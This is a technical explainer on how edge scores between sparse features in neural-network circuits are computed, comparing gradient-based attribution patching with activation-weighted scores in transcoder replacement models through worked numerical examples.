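# Gradient-based and activation-weighted edge scores in feature circuits

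## What is an edge between two sparse features, and what should its score measure?

A feature circuit is a graph that describes how a neural network arrives at a particular output. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the network's internal activations that often match something a person can name, such as "plural noun" or "Polish surname". Each edge points from one feature to another and has a score for how strongly the first drives the second. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, draw these graphs to learn, for example, how a language model picks *are* over *is* after a plural subject, or how it produces *Austin* when asked for the capital of the state containing *Dallas*. One prompt can produce millions of possible edges, so researchers also use the score to decide which ones to keep.

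The two main ways to compute an edge's score can rank the same edges differently. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the nodes are and what the score is supposed to measure.

### Features and the dictionaries that find them

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, a small nonlinear network, works on each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Layer 9's input therefore still includes whatever layer 3 added, unless something in between has cancelled it, so it makes sense to draw an edge between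 features several layers apart.

Individual neurons make poor nodes because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The feature directions must then overlap, and they need not line up with single neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sparse sum of features plus an error, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write as

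x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is its activation on this input, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the error, which is what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training favours a small error and few nonzero activations, so nearly all of the fᵢ are zero on any one token. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as dimensions for Pythia-70M and eight times as many for Gemma-2-2B. Including the error makes the equation exact, so a researcher can treat the features and the error as if they were parts of the model's own computation, and give the error its own node in the graph.

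A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained instead to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's activation depends mostly on the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP's input, and the feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the predicted output.

An SAE feature before an MLP is connected to one after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection can change from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. This one observation does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature would still do so on other prompts. A transcoder feature bridges the MLP, so the remaining connection between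 two transcoder features is much simpler.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens paths through the graph. In one comparison, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

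An edge score can be no more meaningful than the two nodes it joins, and none of these dictionaries guarantees that its features are the ones the model uses. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature people can describe well may play no part in the network's computation. They also note that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Dictionaries may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits of MLP neurons about as small as those built from SAE features.

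### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's full computation, made up of nodes and the directed edges between them. Besides features and error terms, the nodes usually include the input tokens and the output logits (the raw scores the model assigns to each possible next token). The same feature at two token positions normally counts as two nodes.

To find out whether a node matters, researchers intervene on it. They first choose a metric m, a single number that summarises the behaviour. In the running example of Marks and colleagues, the clean input is "The teacher", the counterfactual input is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of *are* minus that of *is*. They run the model on the clean input, but overwrite one activation a with the value it takes on the counterfactual input. This is patching. The indirect effect of a is the resulting change in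 the metric:

IE(a) = m(x with a set to a_patch) − m(x)

A large positive value means that this one activation strongly pushes the model from *is* towards *are*. The sign convention varies between papers, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) subtract in the other order in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. The word "indirect" can be misleading. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to language models, and it refers to the part of the *input's* effect that passes through a. As a measure of a's own effect, the same quantity includes every path from a to the output.

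Instead of taking the replacement value from a counterfactual input, a researcher can ablate the activation by setting it to zero or to its mean over a dataset. The replacement value is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline changes what the experiment tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half plural, the mean removes grammatical number but keeps the fact that there is a subject. Zero is simpler, though *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) objects that it has no special meaning as an activation value. That objection seems weaker for sparse features, which are normally inactive at zero, and Marks and colleagues use zero when they have only a single input and no counterfactual.

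Patching an edge changes the source's value only as an input to one target, rather than to every later node as patching the source itself would. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls edge patching more surgical, and notes that patching all the edges out of a node amounts to patching the node. For an edge from u to d, Marks and colleagues compute the value d would take if u had its patched value while every node between them kept its clean value. They then set d to that value, run the rest of the model, and record the change in m.

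An edge score can measure a direct effect, with the nodes in between held fixed, or a total effect, with those nodes free to respond. Suppose that one extra unit of u adds 2 to d along the residual stream and also raises an intermediate feature by 1, which in turn lowers d by 1.5. The direct effect of u on d is 2, and the total effect is 0.5. If a graph gives the intermediate feature its own node, its edges should normally carry direct effects, because total effects would count the path through that feature twice. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding feature circuits, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) define an edge's weight as a direct effect on the target and a node's weight as a total effect on the output.

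There are too many possible edges to patch each one and keep those that matter. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 active features and roughly 500,000 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). The order of layers and tokens excludes a little under half of them. The 1,000 neurons that Arora and colleagues retain likewise yield up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. The number of pairs grows with the square of both prompt length and the number of active features per token, and recent dictionaries are often less sparse. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 360 features per token, which gives about 6.5 million pairs for a ten-token prompt.

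Measuring an edge's effect on the output takes a separate run of the model. At an assumed hundred runs per second, 500,000 edges take about 80 minutes for one prompt. Repeating that for 300 pairs of sentences, the size of the training set Arora and colleagues use for each of their grammar tasks, would take more than two weeks. Hanna and colleagues consider even ablating each *feature* separately, which needs only one run per feature, computationally demanding for small models. Edge scores are therefore nearly always approximations, and the quantity they approximate needs to be specified.

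### Three things an edge score might measure

An edge's score could measure how sensitive the target is to the source, meaning how much the target would change if the source rose slightly. It could instead measure how much of the target's current activity came from the source, or how much the model's output would change if the edge were removed. People might call all three the edge's "importance", but they are different quantities.

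*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates the first two questions with an example about money. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. With $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, that comes to $115,000. An extra dollar would add $10 if invested in B and only $1.05 if invested in A, yet A supplies $105,000 of the total. (The paper prints B's contribution as $1,000, but its own total requires $10,000.) We can bring in the third question by adding a rule that is not in the original example, which is that the fund pays out at most $100,000.

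| Question | Investment A | Investment B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capital per extra dollar invested | $1.05 | $10 |
| Part of the present $115,000 | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Fall in the payout if the investor withdraws it | $90,000 | $0 |

The investments correspond to two source features, the capital to the target's input, and the payout to the model's output. B has the higher sensitivity but the lower contribution, and withdrawing it doesn't change the payout, because the total stays above the cap without it. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

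A target's sensitivity to a source and the source's contribution to the target differ especially widely when features are sparse. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and an inactive source contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, even if the target is highly sensitive to it. The bare gradient measures only sensitivity, so it is a poor guide to what happened on a particular prompt, although it is the right quantity for predicting the effect of a small change to the source.

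Choosing between contribution and the effect of removal is harder. Contribution is more useful for explaining why a feature activated, while the effect of removal is more useful for predicting the result of an experiment or deciding what can safely be left out of a circuit. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two are equal in a linear model, where multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same answer as removing the input and measuring the change. Language models are not linear, and the cap in the example shows how much a single nonlinearity can make the two differ.

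### Judging the circuit as a whole

Once the scores have picked out a circuit C, researchers test it by ablation. Let m(M) be the average metric for the full model, m(∅) the average with every node ablated, and m(C) the average with every node *outside* the circuit set to its mean. Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, use two measures:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

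completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The complement M∖C is everything in the model except the circuit C. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves by itself, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that survives when the circuit is removed, ideally 0. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the complement 0.85, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out features that work against the behaviour.

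The "completeness score" reported by Ameisen and colleagues is a different quantity. It reflects how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features rather than error terms, and higher is better. Both formulas above involve ablating nodes, so a circuit with the right features but the wrong edges between them can still do well. They therefore test edge scores only through the features those scores lead a researcher to keep.

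### Two families of score

The common scores fall into two families. A gradient-based score multiplies a gradient taken through the original model by the source's change in activation, which estimates with little compute how an intervention would change the output. An activation-weighted score multiplies the source's activation by its linear weight onto the target in a replacement model, a copy of the model made linear around one prompt, so it measures contribution within that copy. Hanna and colleagues describe gradient-based estimates as faster than ablation but lower in quality, and say activation-weighted scores give exact direct effects. Two of the four researchers also helped develop the activation-weighted method. The effects are exact for the linear copy, whose attention patterns are frozen, but the original model may respond differently to interventions.

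## How does a gradient-based score rate an edge?

Gradient-based scores treat the model as roughly linear near the clean input, which avoids running it once for every candidate edge. Multiplying the gradient of the metric with respect to an activation by the change patching would make to that activation estimates how much the metric would change. Researchers first used this approximation on nodes, and the edge formula applies it twice.

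### Attribution patching

The node version is called attribution patching, and Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed it as a fast substitute for patching itself. Let a be an activation and m the metric. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

m(x with a set to a_patch) ≈ m(x) + ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

so the estimated indirect effect of the node is

score(a) = ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

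with the gradient taken on the clean run. In the running example, suppose a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the gradient of m with respect to it is 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, a prediction that patching in this one feature would raise m by 0.6. The feature has a gradient even though it is inactive on the clean input, because the gradient is just the slope of m along the feature's direction, ∇ₓm · vᵢ.

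Scoring every node this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each input, give a_clean and a_patch for all nodes. The backward pass starts from the single number m and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, computing each layer's derivatives from those of the layers after it. This one pass gives the derivative of m with respect to every activation. Each node's score then takes one multiplication, or a dot product if the node is a vector.

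Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention sublayers), so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B. They use attribution patching as a first filter and then patch the highest-ranked nodes to check them. False negatives are therefore the more serious error, because a node with a wrongly low score may never be checked.

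Linear scores also add up. An SAE's features and error term sum exactly to the activation vector, apart from a constant, so their scores sum exactly to the score of the whole vector. This would also be true of a dictionary of random directions, so it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. Scores from different layers don't add up this way. Nanda notes that the scores of heads within layer 7 sum to the layer's score, but that one can't add the score of a head in layer 8. The layer 7 score already includes any effect that passes through layer 8.

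The score also depends on the direction of patching. Nanda's post mostly patches clean activations into the counterfactual run and takes the gradient there, whereas Marks and colleagues patch counterfactual activations into the clean run. Suppose a model produces some behaviour whenever feature A *or* feature B is active, and the clean input activates both. Patching either feature into the counterfactual run restores the behaviour, so both appear important. Removing either one from the clean run changes nothing, because the other is still active. Patching into the counterfactual run therefore finds sufficient activations, while patching into the clean run finds necessary ones. A gradient score estimates the result of whichever experiment the researcher chose, with some approximation error.

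### The edge formula

For an edge from u to d, exact patching first finds the new value of d and then the resulting change in m. Marks and colleagues replace both steps with slopes. The change in d is approximately its direct gradient with respect to u, times the change in u. The change in m is approximately its gradient with respect to d, times the change in d. Together these give

score(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_{u,stop(M)} d · (u_patch − u_clean)

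where M is the set of nodes between u and d, and "stop(M)" means that the calculation treats them as constants.

The last factor is how much the source changes between the two inputs. The middle factor converts this into a change in the target, counting only the direct route. The first factor converts the change in the target into a change in the metric. Nothing is frozen for this factor, so it includes every path from d to the output. An edge score therefore measures the source's direct effect on the target, weighted by the target's total effect on the output.

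In the previous section's example, each unit of u adds 2 to d directly and subtracts 1.5 through an intermediate feature, k. Suppose that patching raises u by 3, k changes only because of u, u and k affect the metric only through d, and each unit of d adds 0.4 to the metric.

| Edge | Metric gradient at target | Direct gradient | Change in source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u → d | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
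| u → k | −0.6 | 1 | 3 | −1.8 |
| k → d | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3 | −1.8 |

The scores of the two edges leaving u sum to 0.6. This is also u's node score, since the metric's total gradient with respect to u is 0.4 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.2 and u changes by 3. By the chain rule, the two match whenever the graph includes all the edges out of a node, including those to error terms. Without the stop-gradient, the edge from u to d would score 0.6, which would hide its large direct effect and double-count the route through k.

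A positive score means that patching the edge should raise m, not that the source excites the target. Suppose a singular-noun feature falls from 3 to 0 when "teacher" becomes "teachers". It excites a feature that promotes singular verbs, with a direct gradient of 2, and each unit of that second feature lowers m by 0.4. The score is (−0.4) × 2 × (−3) = 2.4, the same as for the edge from u to d above. A negative score can come from a source that excites a target that lowers m, or from one that suppresses a target that raises m. Marks and colleagues draw edges with positive effects in blue and counterproductive ones in red, so a reader who wants to know whether one feature excites another needs the middle factor, the direct gradient, by itself.

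The bare gradient is only the middle factor of this formula. With the full formula, if a source has the same activation on both inputs, all its edges score zero, however sensitive their targets are to it. For example, a feature that fires on any noun might be essential for predicting a verb at all, but its edges would score zero in a singular–plural comparison if it responded equally to "teacher" and "teachers". Researchers often want to exclude such features, because they designed the pair of inputs to isolate grammatical number.

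### What the stop-gradient does

A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, so any path through a node frozen this way contributes nothing to the gradient.

In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, edges join neighbouring components. Features in the residual stream connect to the attention and MLP outputs of the next layer, those outputs connect to the residual stream after the layer, and each residual stream position also connects directly to the next one. Only these residual-to-residual edges have other components between source and target. When the attention and MLP outputs are held constant, the source can affect the target only through the residual stream. The source feature adds its direction v_u to the stream, and the target's encoder takes the dot product of the stream with a vector w_d. The middle factor is therefore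 w_d · v_u on every prompt where the target is active, and zero if the target's ReLU is off on the clean input. For edges into an MLP output feature, the gradient passes through the MLP's neurons, so its value depends on the state of those neurons on that input.

An earlier version of the paper removed the indirect paths by subtraction instead. It took the total gradient of d with respect to u and subtracted, for each node k in between, the gradient of d with respect to k times the gradient of k with respect to u. This works for Pythia-70M, the only model in that version, because its attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel. In a model where attention feeds the MLP, both subtracted terms would include the path from u through attention and then the MLP to d, so the path would be removed twice and one would have to add it back. Stop-gradients avoid this problem, so they are safer for models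 with sequential sublayers.

### Getting the gradients out of a real model

An ordinary language model doesn't contain SAE features, so the software can't compute gradients with respect to them. Marks and colleagues therefore add the SAE to the forward pass, replacing the activation at each component with its SAE decomposition, including the error term. This leaves the activation's value unchanged but makes each feature and error term a variable that the software can differentiate with respect to.

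Without a stop-gradient on the error, every feature gets a gradient of zero. The error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction, so if feature i rises by one unit, the reconstruction increases by vᵢ, the error decreases by vᵢ, and their sum stays the same. The stop-gradient prevents this by keeping the error fixed while the feature varies.

That creates a second problem, since gradients can now reach earlier layers only through the SAE's encoder. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct would be missing from the gradient of every earlier node. Marks and colleagues therefore copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation onto the original activation, which they call a pass-through gradient. Because the two activations are equal, this restores the gradient that the unmodified model would have had.

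Error nodes need one more trick. A feature's activation is one number, but an error term is a vector with as many entries as the model has dimensions, 512 in Pythia-70M. The middle factor for an edge into an error node is therefore a whole matrix of derivatives, and computing it directly would take 512 backward passes. The score only needs that matrix multiplied by the metric's gradient, however. For a constant row vector A and a vector y that depends on u,

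A ∇_u y = ∇_u (A y)

and A y is a single number. So the software first computes ∇_d m, treats the result as a constant, takes its dot product with the error vector, and differentiates that. Two backward passes are enough.

Scoring edges still takes more computation than scoring nodes. One backward pass from m gives all the node scores, but the middle factor in an edge score is a derivative of d, so each target needs its own pass. A pass from one target gives the gradients for all the sources in a component that feeds it, so the computation grows with the number of targets instead of the number of pairs. Marks and colleagues reduce it further by choosing the nodes first and scoring only the edges among them. Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M has 86 nodes, which leaves at most 3,655 pairs.

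### Averages, thresholds and baselines

A score from one pair of sentences may reflect a quirk of those sentences, so researchers average over many. The code that Marks and colleagues released typically uses 100 examples to find a circuit. They keep token positions separate for sentences built on a template, where the fourth word always plays the same role, and average each edge across examples. Positions don't correspond in ordinary text, so they sum an edge's scores over all positions, then average across examples. Each feature then appears once in the graph.

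They average signed scores and take the absolute value afterwards. An edge that raises the metric by 1 on half the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half averages to zero and is dropped, even though it matters on every example. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each example's score first, which would give the same edge a score of 1. Signed averages favour edges that play a consistent role, and I expect most readers of a circuit diagram assume its edges do.

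Marks and colleagues then keep only the nodes and edges whose average scores exceed a cutoff in absolute value. The cutoffs are 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges in the 86-node circuit, 0.5 and 0.05 for simple agreement in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.25 and 0.001 for a circuit that predicts "to" after verbs such as "remember". They set the agreement cutoffs by hand to keep the number of features they had to label manageable, so a missing edge may have scored just below a cutoff chosen for convenience.

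The edge cutoff has no effect on the faithfulness and completeness results for these circuits, because node scores alone determine which nodes remain. (In their experiments Marks and colleagues compute the node scores with integrated gradients, a more expensive relative of attribution patching.)

With the zero baseline that Marks and colleagues use for single inputs, the last factor of the edge formula becomes −u_clean. Edges from inactive sources then score zero, and a general noun feature that dropped out of the singular–plural comparison can reappear. A helpful edge has a negative score if m is the log probability of the correct token, because removing the edge would lower m. Its score is positive if m is the *negative* log probability, which Marks and colleagues use when searching for new behaviours.

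### Edges between whole components

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to a coarser graph, whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs instead of features. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it as a way to find circuits without patching each edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the score of an edge from u to v as

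(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and counterfactual inputs, and ∇_v L is the gradient of a loss with respect to the *input* of v. They obtain the loss by putting a minus sign in front of the metric, so a positive EAP score predicts that patching the edge would hurt performance.

This formula has no middle factor because the direct gradient from u's output to v's input is the identity. The input of v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so if u's output changes by some vector, its contribution to v's input changes by the same vector. The formula also needs no stop-gradient, since the estimate adds u's change straight to v's input without passing it through any other component. Syed and colleagues show that the gradient for an edge equals the gradient at its endpoint, and one ordinary backward pass from the loss computes the gradient at every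 endpoint. EAP can therefore score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with two forward passes and one backward pass. An edge between SAE features needs its own derivative because it ends after the target's encoder and nonlinearity.

EAP loses detail because it gives each edge one score, even though a head's output may carry grammatical number, gender and much else. If number raises the metric and gender lowers it, the two effects partly cancel in that score. A feature circuit can give number and gender separate edges.

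Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over pairs of inputs and keep the k highest-scoring edges. The edge scores therefore determine the circuit, unlike in the feature circuits above. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one, doesn't work as the metric for this method. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific metrics, such as the difference between two logits.

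### Differentiating a feature's contribution to the loss

Another variant keeps SAE features as nodes but builds the edge score in a different order. It first estimates the target's contribution to the loss as d · ∂L/∂d, its activation times its gradient. It then differentiates this whole product with respect to the source and multiplies by the source's activation. By the product rule, the result has two parts:

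u · ∂L/∂d · ∂d/∂u + u · d · ∂(∂L/∂d)/∂u

The first part is the formula of Marks and colleagues with a zero baseline and the opposite sign, provided the calculation again excludes paths through intermediate nodes. The second part measures how much the source changes the slope of the loss with respect to the target. If the software treats that slope as a constant, the second part is zero and the two methods agree.

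If the slope of the loss with respect to d changes with u, the ordinary gradient score can differ a good deal from the variant that also differentiates the slope. Let d = 2u and L = d², with u = 1. Removing u lowers the loss from 4 to 0, a true effect of 4. The ordinary score is 1 × 4 × 2 = 8, twice the true effect. Differentiating the slope adds another 8, so the variant gives 16. Two implementations that both multiply an activation by a gradient can therefore produce different edge weights from the same features, depending on whether they hold the slope constant.

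## How does an activation-weighted score rate an edge?

An activation-weighted score rates an edge between SAE features by multiplying the source feature's activation by a weight. It is computed in a copy of the model whose features connect to each other linearly, and building that copy takes most of the effort. Using the copy avoids the MLP neurons, whereas a gradient-based score for an edge that crosses an MLP depends on which neurons are active on the prompt.

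### Why SAE features have no fixed weight across an MLP

Let z be the activation of an SAE feature before an MLP, z′ the activation of one after it, and y the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues write the source's activation times its gradient as

z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

The first factor should vary from prompt to prompt, because it measures how active the source is. But the last factor, the slope from z to z′, also varies, so it doesn't give a single weight between the two features. Suppose that each unit of z adds 1 to the inputs of two ReLU neurons, and that the first neuron's output raises z′ by 2 per unit while the second's lowers it by 3. The slope is then 2 on a prompt where only the first neuron is active, −1 where both are, and 0 where neither is. The average of these slopes might not describe any actual prompt. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, so the slope can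 take many more values.

A transcoder solves the problem even though it also has a nonlinearity. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that a transcoder's hidden units are themselves the interpretable features. Its nonlinearity is therefore inside a node of the graph, where it determines whether that feature is active, whereas the MLP's nonlinearities are on the edge between two SAE features.

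Replacing the MLP in this way does not seem to make the features much worse. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features, chosen at random from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two kinds of dictionary in an image-generation model, using identical architectures and training. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six places tested.

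### Splitting the score into two factors

The derivation starts from the target. A transcoder feature in a later layer has activation

ReLU(e_t · x + b_t)

where e_t is its encoder vector, x is the MLP's input at that layer and b_t is a constant. If the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so apart from the constant its activation is e_t · x. The vector x is a sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. An earlier MLP therefore contributes e_t · MLP(x′), where x′ is that MLP's own input.

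If the earlier layer's transcoder approximates its MLP well, then MLP(x′) is close to Σ_s a_s d_s, where a_s is the activation of feature s and d_s is its decoder vector. The contribution of one feature s is therefore

a_s · (d_s · e_t)

The activation a_s depends on the prompt, but the dot product d_s · e_t is the same for every prompt because training has fixed both vectors. If the dot product is 0.5, the source contributes 2 to the target when its activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1.

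Ge and colleagues call this property edge invariance. If a feature's main contributor is active on a new prompt, the feature will probably be active there too, unless something else suppresses it. A researcher can also use the fixed factor without running any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how much each token would directly contribute to the feature. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames. The fixed factor is harder to interpret between pairs of features, because features that never occur together can still have large weights between them.

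Many edges also run from one token position to another, and these must pass through attention. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in proportion to its attention weights, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix W_OV. If the head gives the source's position an attention weight α, the contribution through that head is

a_s · α · (e_t · W_OV d_s)

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weight as fixed because it depends on the prompt in a complicated way. The formula therefore accounts for what the head moves but not for why it attends to that position. They also treat layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before each sublayer, as multiplication by a constant measured on the prompt.

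### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues apply these steps to the whole model at once.

| Part of the original model | In the replacement model |
|---|---|
| MLP sublayers | Transcoder features plus a constant error term |
| Attention patterns | Frozen at their values on this prompt |
| Normalisation denominators | Frozen at their values on this prompt |
| Residual connections and W_OV matrices | Unchanged, since they are already linear |

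The error term is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction, at each layer and token position. Adding it back makes the copy's outputs match the original's exactly on this one prompt. This correction guarantees the match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues call this the *local* replacement model to distinguish it from a general one they also test, which has no error terms and nothing frozen. With their largest dictionary, the general version of an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

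The edge score in the local model is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The score sums over layers because a cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector d_{s,ℓ} for each layer ℓ it contributes to. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target's. For example, a feature in layer 3 can reach a target in layer 6 through what it adds at layers 3, 4 and 5, and the edge combines all three. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) uses that form for Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text.

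The frozen Jacobian J_ℓ is a matrix describing how a change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the target's input. The software computes it with attention patterns, normalisation denominators and all MLP outputs held constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant blocks every path through another feature, so the edge score measures a direct effect. The stop-gradient in the formula of Marks and colleagues also blocks these paths.

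The Jacobian is a sum over every remaining route from source to target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head. If two features are at the same position, with two attention layers of 12 heads each between them, there are 13 × 13 = 169 routes. One of these uses no attention and contributes the virtual weight, which is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is the same on every prompt, but w varies because the other routes depend on attention patterns. (Yang and colleagues use "virtual weight" for all of w.) *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that dozens of attention components can carry a single edge, so its score doesn't show which heads were responsible.

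Token embeddings and error terms are also sources in the graph, with their own vectors in place of a_s d_{s,ℓ}. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them. For an output logit, the target vector is that token's unembedding vector (the one whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit) minus the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any contribution that raises all logits equally, since this doesn't change the probabilities.

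One backward pass scores every edge into a target, without building J_ℓ or considering each route separately. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for signs that Qwen-3 models choose a later word before writing the words leading up to it, describes the procedure. The software places the target's encoder vector at the target's input as if it were a gradient, then runs the backward pass through the frozen model. The edge score for each earlier node is the dot product of the gradient arriving there with the node's output vector.

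*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the targets to the 7,500 most influential features and reports times from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Incoming edges add up to the target's input

Because everything between nodes is linear, the edges into a feature account for its whole pre-activation h_t, the value that goes into its nonlinearity:

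h_t = b_t + Σ_features A(s→t) + Σ_embeddings A(s→t) + Σ_errors A(s→t)

Here b_t collects all the constant terms, including the feature's own bias. The feature's activation equals h_t if that is above its threshold, and zero otherwise. (The formula printed by Ameisen and colleagues adds up the weights w instead of the scores A, which appears to be a slip. Yang and colleagues print the sum with A.)

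Edges can be negative, so one source can contribute more than 100% of a feature's activation. Ge and colleagues study a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, using text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]". An earlier feature for the opening bracket contributes 104.1% of the bracket feature's activation at one of the 1s, 102.6% at the 2 and 314.2% at the 3. One bracket closes before the 3, and a feature for closing brackets cancels much of the contribution from the opening ones. The bracket feature stays active there because one bracket is still open.

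### From edges to paths

An edge score describes a source's effect on one target, which is usually not the output. A large edge doesn't help explain the output if its target has no effect on the output. Raw scores are also hard to compare across targets, since 2 units may be most of one feature's input and a tiny part of another's. Yang and colleagues drop every edge whose absolute score is below a cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues instead estimate how much of the output's input can be traced back to each node.

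They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each target's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (Ameisen and colleagues reuse the letter A for it.) An entry of N is the strength of a one-step path. The entries of N² add up the strengths of all two-step paths, where a path's strength is the product of its edges, and N³ does the same for three steps. Total influence is therefore

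B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards, so no path is longer than the graph and the series ends.

In the earlier example, u adds 2 to d per unit and also raises k, which lowers d by 1.5 per unit. We assume that u has activation 3, nothing else feeds k or d, and d is the output.

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge score | Share of target's input |
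|---|---|---|---|---|
| u → k | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| u → d | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.57 |
| k → d | 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 0.43 |

The edges into d sum to 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is its value. The influence of k on d is 0.43. The influence of u on d is 0.57 directly plus 1 × 0.43 through k. This totals 1, as expected, because everything in the graph starts from u. The two routes have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the signed sum but add up in B. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is in producing the output, but not whether the node raised or lowered it.

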